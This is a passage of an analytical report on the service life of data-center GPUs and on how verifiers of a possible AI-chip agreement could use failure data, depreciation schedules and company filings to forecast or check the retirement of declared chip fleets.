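Heat strongly affected how long the GPUs lasted. Fans blew cold air up from the bottom of each cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same data, also finds that GPUs in the top third survived less well than those at the bottom. Goedecke reads from the published survival curves that over 95 percent of GPUs in the bottom third lasted three years. After six years, survival was still above 90 percent in the coolest positions there and above 60 percent in the warmest. Two owners of the same chip could therefore lose quite different shares of their GPUs, and neither depreciation schedule would show the difference.

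Oak Ridge shut Titan down because it had a much faster machine, Summit, with 27,648 V100s. Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory ever replaced the machine's GPUs on a large scale. In both cases, thousands of GPUs left service together after six or seven years, whatever their individual condition.

The replacements would also have made a declaration of Titan's GPUs harder to verify. More than 30,000 different GPUs passed through its 18,688 positions. An inspector would have had to check serial numbers, not just count GPUs, to notice the more than 11,000 new ones installed over seven years. Without a record of the corroded resistor, replacements on that scale might have looked like an attempt to swap declared chips for undeclared ones.

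### Failure rates in newer clusters

Current accelerators draw much more power than Titan's, so they may wear out differently. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Faults in the GPUs or the links between them caused 148 of these, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. In the Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov converts these figures into a failure rate of about 9 percent a year.

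The arithmetic is right, since 220 faults among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days is 9.1 percent a year, but one of the inputs is doubtful. Shilov gives the 148 faults as 30.1 percent of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35 percent of 419. If the percentage is correct and the count is wrong, the yearly rate is about 8 percent.

The larger problem is that engineers can often restart a GPU after a fault, so an interruption to training doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died. The 9 percent figure is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of these GPUs that failed permanently. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, 75 percent would survive for three years at that rate and 57 percent for six. Shilov adds that failures probably become more common after the first year, in which case fewer would survive.

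*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzed two and a half years of error records from a system with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. It found that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the average time between errors. At Meta, memory faults were about half as common as other GPU faults. The first source counts all errors, while Meta's figures count only interruptions to training. The gap between their results is a reason not to treat any published error rate as a retirement rate.

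Cui's estimate of spare capacity is more useful to a verifier. An operator would need between 5 and 20 percent more machines than the work itself requires to keep a large system running despite GPU failures. Google's Ironwood supercomputer has a similar margin. It has 9,216 TPUs in blocks of 64, and Jouppi and colleagues explain that it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 blocks left as substitutes, which is 1,024 chips, or 11 percent of the machine. An inspector who found a tenth of a declared cluster idle or under repair should therefore not conclude that its owner was retiring it.

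Newer data from Google measure lost time instead of lost chips. While training Gemini 2.5 across several TPU v5p supercomputers of 8,960 chips each, Google achieved 93 percent of the progress it would have made without failures and recoveries. It achieved 97 percent with an earlier model, Gemini 1.0, on a smaller scale. A chip can also age in ways that neither figure captures well. Jouppi and colleagues warn that defects, some caused by ageing, can make a chip return wrong results without reporting an error. Ironwood has built-in tests to catch these errors. An owner might retire a chip that makes them, or move it to less important work, even though it still runs.

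### The claim of one to three years

Press reports have given a much shorter lifetime. In October 2024, Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that data-center GPUs may last only one to three years. According to the article, GPUs in use 60 to 70 percent of the time typically last one to two years, and three at most.

The source was a post on X by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor, who quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet. Shilov couldn't verify who the architect was, but found the claim believable because a modern GPU dissipates 700 watts or more. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* later repeated the figure from the same post and calculated that a data center with hundreds of thousands of GPUs might go through at least 300,000 in the time a home computer uses up one. These articles, and any others that repeat them, count as one piece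 of evidence because they all rely on the same post.

The architect said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", which sounds like a personal estimate, and the quotation includes no count of failed chips. Goedecke suspects it came from a paid interview for investors, because Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots from a company that arranges such interviews. He argues that experts in these interviews have a reason to sound more certain than they are. This is his inference, and a paid expert could still be right.

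The other evidence makes the claim hard to accept as a general rule. Jean Zay's GPUs are in use for a larger share of the time than the architect assumed, and they last five to six years before moving to lighter work. Google's own TPUs have run for more than twice the supposed maximum. If half of all H100s failed within 18 months, at a steady rate, about 1,100 of the 16,384 in Meta's cluster would have failed in 54 days, but Meta recorded 220 GPU faults of all kinds.

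The architect may have meant only how long a GPU stays in the most demanding work, for which three years would be reasonable.

Failure data from young chips are not enough to predict when the chips will be retired. After two years, Titan's GPUs were failing at 0.3 percent a year, yet Oak Ridge had replaced half of them by the middle of 2017. If the H100 has a hidden defect of the same kind, Meta's 54 days of training on new chips would not have revealed it. A verifier could get an earlier warning by asking owners to report failures by model and age, since a fault like Titan's should appear in the oldest chips first.

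## Forecasting the retirement of a declared fleet from public filings

Suppose a US-listed company declares 100,000 H100-class accelerators, which it installed at an even pace during 2024. They cost $40,000 each, including a share of the server and network, or $4 billion in total. The verifier wants to use the declaration and the company's published accounts to find out when the chips will leave service.

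### How many chips remain each year

If the company retires each chip on the day its depreciation schedule ends, it will retire the whole fleet during 2029 on a five-year schedule and during 2030 on a six-year one. Recorded retirements are more spread out. Azure withdrew its youngest M60 and V100 servers after a little under five years, and Oak Ridge ran its supercomputers for six or seven. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, three years after Azure withdrew the same chip. He counts nine years from the chip's launch, so many of Google's P100s may have been less than nine years old.

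The last column of the table therefore spreads retirement ages evenly between five and nine years.

| End of year | Five-year schedule | Six-year schedule | Recorded ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2029 | 0 | 100,000 | 87,500 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 62,500 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 37,500 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0 | 12,500 |

One company's fleet probably won't shrink as smoothly as the figures in the last column. Azure withdrew its V100s from most regions on a single day, and this company might also retire most of its fleet within a few months. The verifier should therefore read the 62,500 for the end of 2030 as roughly a five in eight chance that the company still has nearly all its chips.

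The even spread is a guess based on a few decisions by Microsoft, Google and one laboratory, mostly about chips they bought before the AI boom. It also leaves out chips that are still running, such as Google's old TPUs, so the true spread probably extends later.

Failures should make little difference to the forecast unless the chips have a hidden defect like Titan's. Zeoli cites replacement data from Delta, a supercomputer at the US research center NCSA. Its operators replaced four cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and two among 608 H100s over 146 days, which he gives as yearly rates of 0.36 percent and 0.82 percent. At the H100 rate, the declared fleet would lose about 4,000 chips in its first five years. But that rate is based on only two replacements, so the true figure could easily be 0.1 percent or 3 percent.

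The recorded ages imply that the chips could leave the fleet at any time from the start of 2029 to the end of 2033. If the company updated its declaration every quarter, it would file 20 updates in that period, and the verifier couldn't predict which would show the drop. Even if the only uncertainty were whether the chips last five years or six, the drop could appear in any of eight updates. The verifier could better predict the next update from withdrawal notices like Azure's.

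The schedule is more useful for the years before 2029. A company that has announced no early retirements should lose few chips in those years other than those that fail. If the declared number fell by 30,000 in 2028, the verifier should ask why.

### Testing a claim that 30,000 chips retired early

Suppose the company answers that it retired the 30,000 chips after four years. They cost $1.2 billion. On a six-year schedule, the company has charged $800 million of this as depreciation and still has $400 million of net book value, or about $13,300 a chip. It must write off this amount or recover it by selling the chips:

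- If the company scrapped the chips without planning to, it records a loss of $400 million.
- If it decided a year earlier to scrap them, it had $600 million left on the books at that point. It charges all of this in the final year, instead of the usual $200 million.
- If it sold them for $15,000 each, it receives $450 million and records a gain of $50 million. The accounts show no extra expense, but the cash-flow statement should include the proceeds, and the chips may be running for a new owner.

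In all three cases, $1.2 billion of original cost should also leave the company's property accounts.

The amount left to write off depends heavily on the age of the chips.

| Age at retirement | Net book value of 30,000 chips | Chips it would take to leave $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $800 million | 37,500 |
| Three years | $600 million | 50,000 |
| Four years | $400 million | 75,000 |
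| Five years | $200 million | 150,000 |
| Six years or more | none | no number is enough |

The test works best for the newest chips, which are probably the ones a verifier would most want to find. A party that wanted to hide chips could wait until they were older. If the company said in 2031 that it had scrapped the same 30,000 chips, it would have no expense to record, and the balance-sheet calculation used for Meta could detect the $1.2 billion removal only roughly.

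### Whether a filing would show $400 million

US companies have to disclose a charge separately only if it is material, so whether they must disclose a given charge depends on the size of the company. Mint gives recent depreciation figures for Alphabet and Oracle, along with analysts' forecasts for 2029.

| | Latest depreciation | $400 million as a share | Forecast for 2029 | $400 million as a share |
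|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $21.1 billion (2025) | 1.9 percent | almost $78 billion | 0.5 percent |
| Oracle | $3.9 billion (fiscal 2025) | 10 percent | more than $33 billion | 1.2 percent |

The company in the example retired its chips in 2028, so the 2029 shares are more relevant. At Alphabet's size, an outsider couldn't distinguish the charge from ordinary growth unless the company disclosed it. Amazon did publish the cost of its early retirements in 2024 and 2025, but that was about $1.5 billion. CoreWeave would find it much harder to omit a $400 million charge, which is eight times its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026.

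The charge may also be hard to find. According to Mint, each of the five hyperscalers spreads depreciation across income statement lines such as cost of revenue and research and development, rather than listing it as a separate expense. The railroads Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern do list it separately.

The verifier can learn more from a missing charge than from a recorded one. If a company the size of CoreWeave claimed to have scrapped 30,000 four-year-old chips but recorded no loss, extra depreciation or sale, the claim would almost certainly be false. A recorded loss of $400 million would be weaker evidence that the claim was true, because the loss might relate to other equipment.

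Filings are therefore better for checking an early retirement than for forecasting one. A verifier can check it using only the purchase price, the installation date and the depreciation schedule, which are all settled by the time the company claims the retirement. Forecasting it would mean predicting rents, power supplies and the company's plans several years ahead. The check fails if the claimed retirement is small relative to the company's size or if the chips are fully depreciated.

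The check is also fairly quick. Companies file a quarterly report within 40 or 45 days of the end of the quarter, so if they retire chips on the first day of a quarter, the charge should appear in a filing about 130 days later. The wait could become longer, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports each year with one six-month report, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The longest wait after a retirement early in the year would then be about 220 days. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits. Some companies would probably still prepare quarterly accounts, because their lenders may require them.

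### Chips outside the owner's accounts

Even a large charge wouldn't identify the chip model or the site, and many chips don't appear in the accounts of the company that uses them.

Rented chips are the largest group. *Commitments and Contingencies* shows that Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, in addition to its firm cloud contracts. The amount falls if the provider finds other customers. Meta's accounts therefore can't show how many of these chips it will use, or when their owner will retire them. Feeley (2026) points out in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that an owner can keep using a written-off chip, move it to lighter work or rent it out, options that a company renting chips doesn't have.

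Leased buildings make it harder to know where chips are. The credit-rating firm Moody's counted $662 billion of data-center leases that the five hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). A Moody's analyst described these leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet" rather than hidden, and the companies disclose the totals in footnotes.

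Moody's also found that hyperscalers were asking for shorter initial leases with options to renew, because AI equipment typically has a useful life of only four to six years. The end of the first term would be a natural time to retire the chips in a building, since the company must renew the lease or move out. But companies include a renewal in their lease liabilities only if they are reasonably certain to use it, which Lichtenberg takes to mean a likelihood of more than 70 percent. If a company leaves the renewal out, an outsider can't tell whether it plans to leave or is undecided.

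Some hyperscalers reassure landlords by guaranteeing the value of the buildings they lease. Meta signed data center leases that start in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, and guaranteed up to $28 billion of residual value. It recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged a payout not probable. A separate financing company could own chips in much the same way. If the company using the chips didn't have to consolidate the financing company, its accounts would show neither the purchase of the chips nor their retirement.

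Chips held for sale have no depreciation schedule because they are inventory, which doesn't depreciate. Alphabet now sells TPU systems to other companies, and its finance chief said that unsold systems will appear as inventory, according to Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*. Once Alphabet sells a system, only the buyer's accounts could show when its chips are retired, and the buyer may not publish them.

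If a party moved 30,000 chips from a listed company to a ministry or a privately held firm, the verifier's public evidence would no longer cover them.

### What Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu disclose

An agreement would probably need to include China, and the largest Chinese cloud companies are publicly listed. Alibaba depreciates "computer equipment and software" over three to five years and assumes no residual value. If it owned the fleet in the example, the schedules would end between 2027 and 2029. But US export controls make H100-class chips hard to replace in China, so Alibaba has good reason to keep them longer than an American company would. A verifier who took the shorter schedule at face value could expect Alibaba to retire its chips before American companies do, when it is likely to retire them later.

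The shorter schedule also weakens the write-off test. If 30,000 chips were retired after four years, the write-off would be $240 million on a five-year schedule and nothing on a three-year one. But a $400 million write-off would be easier to notice at Alibaba than at Alphabet. Alibaba's impairments of long-lived assets, which exclude goodwill and licensed copyrights, were 3.3 billion yuan (about $480 million) in the year to March 2026.

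Alibaba and Baidu use US accounting rules but file with the SEC as foreign private issuers, which don't file 10-Qs (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). A verifier would therefore rely mainly on their annual reports and the results they publish during the year.

Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, follows international accounting standards, which are more helpful here. IAS 16 requires a company to publish a yearly reconciliation for each class of property, with separate figures for additions, disposals, depreciation and impairments. If computer equipment is its own class, the verifier can read the net book value of disposals directly instead of estimating it by subtraction, as for Meta. The company must also report original cost and accumulated depreciation at the start and end of the year, so fully depreciated chips leave some trace in the figures. The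 reconciliation still doesn't have to identify the chips or their location.

### How far to trust the accounts

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes what a company paid for a chip, which an auditor can compare with the cash spent, from the chip's useful life and depreciation pattern, which are management's judgment. A verifier should therefore trust the cost of equipment bought and removed more than the date its depreciation schedule ends. This is another reason to use the accounts mainly as a check.

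Companies that mislead investors can pay heavily for it, but shareholders sue when they lose money. In October 2024 Alibaba agreed to pay $433.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a US shareholder lawsuit over what it had told investors, including about an antitrust investigation. Shareholders would have little reason to object if a company ran its chips for two years longer than it had predicted.

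A more basic problem with relying on securities law is that the US government enforces it and would also be the party whose declaration was in question. If the government wanted a company to conceal chips, it could decide not to prosecute. A foreign verifier should therefore give the threat of prosecution less weight than an investor would.

Companies might also change their accounts once they knew that verifiers were reading them. Useful lives are the easiest thing to change. Depreciating the $4 billion fleet over five years from the start, instead of six, would raise the yearly charge from $667 million to $800 million but cost no cash. It would also reduce the amount left to write off on 30,000 four-year-old chips from $400 million to $240 million, making a false claim easier to hide. A company could also stop publishing details that the rules don't require, or move its chips to an affiliate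 that doesn't publish accounts.

A false write-off would be harder, because the company would have to remove $1.2 billion of equipment from its books while continuing to run it. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 30,000 chips draw 42 megawatts, which costs about $37 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company would have to explain that bill, and any income from the chips, to its auditor. These may be small obstacles for a government determined to hide chips, but they would matter more for a company acting alone.

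No agreement requiring companies to declare their AI chips exists, so there is no record of how companies would respond to one. They might adjust their useful-life estimates if they knew inspectors would rely on them. The verifier could reduce this risk by using estimates from accounts published before the agreement. Companies estimated the useful life of chips installed in 2024, for example, when they had no reason to think about inspectors, and they would need to explain any later change.

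### The new rule on depreciation

ASU 2024-03, a US accounting rule the FASB issued in November 2024, will make some of these charges easier to find. According to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, companies will have to show in a footnote how much of each relevant expense line on their income statements comes from purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and a similar charge for oil, gas and other natural resources.

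The rule applies to annual reports for fiscal years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to interim reports in fiscal years that begin after 15 December 2027, so the exact dates depend on when each company's fiscal year begins.

| Company | First annual report covered | First interim report covered |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, CoreWeave | 2027 | First quarter of 2028 |
| Alibaba | Year to March 2028 | During the year to March 2029 |
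| Oracle | Year to May 2028 | Quarter to August 2028 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2028 | Quarter to September 2028 |

Companies may adopt the rule early, but Mint reports that few do so with new standards.

A verifier could learn something about how a company uses its chips from how it divides depreciation between research and development and cost of revenue. If the company in the example moved all 100,000 chips from research to serving customers, and it allocated depreciation by use, about $667 million a year would move from research and development to cost of revenue. But depreciation on new research data centers opened in the same year could cancel out the change.

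The rule doesn't require companies to report depreciation on servers separately from depreciation on buildings, so it would not provide a figure for chips. Companies can use reasonable estimates and leave out immaterial items, and most private companies are exempt. Depreciation may also include the cost of assets held under finance leases.

How easily a verifier could check the $400 million claim would depend largely on how the company recorded the expense. In one of Deloitte's examples, an impairment loss is listed separately in the breakdown. If the company recorded accelerated depreciation instead, the $400 million would be included in the ordinary depreciation figure, and the verifier would need the company to explain the increase.

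### What a verifier should ask for

Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to find out how much an outsider could learn. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to others and has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. He still needed a spreadsheet of assumptions. He calls for "a fleet table investors can audit" in the title of a shorter version he published in Forbes.

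A verifier should ask for a similar table, with one entry for each chip model, site and quarter of installation. If the company in the example sold 10,000 chips and destroyed 20,000, each four years after installation, its totals for 2028 might look like this.

| H100-class chips installed in 2024 | Chips | Original cost | Accumulated depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 100,000 | $4.00 billion | $2.33 billion |
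| Depreciation during 2028 | | | + $0.57 billion |
| Sold | − 10,000 | − $0.40 billion | − $0.27 billion |
| Destroyed | − 20,000 | − $0.80 billion | − $0.53 billion |
| End of 2028 | 70,000 | $2.80 billion | $2.10 billion |

The company's auditor could check the dollar columns against the books, and inspectors could check the number of chips against serial numbers. The company should name the buyers of the chips it sold, so that the verifier can look for those chips in another declaration. It should also provide certificates for the chips it destroyed, which a treaty might require anyway.

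The company should also list chips in storage, chips it rents from others, and any retirements it plans in the next 12 months. The planned retirements would be a much better forecast than the depreciation schedule, and the verifier could compare each year's plan with what happened. The company would probably consider these details commercially sensitive, but it could give them to the verifier privately. CoreWeave's lenders already have reason to track the GPUs that secure their loans, so some owners may have most of this information ready.

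The table would also remain useful after the schedule ends. From the end of 2030, accumulated depreciation would equal original cost for every chip still in the fleet, so the verifier would have to rely on the count.
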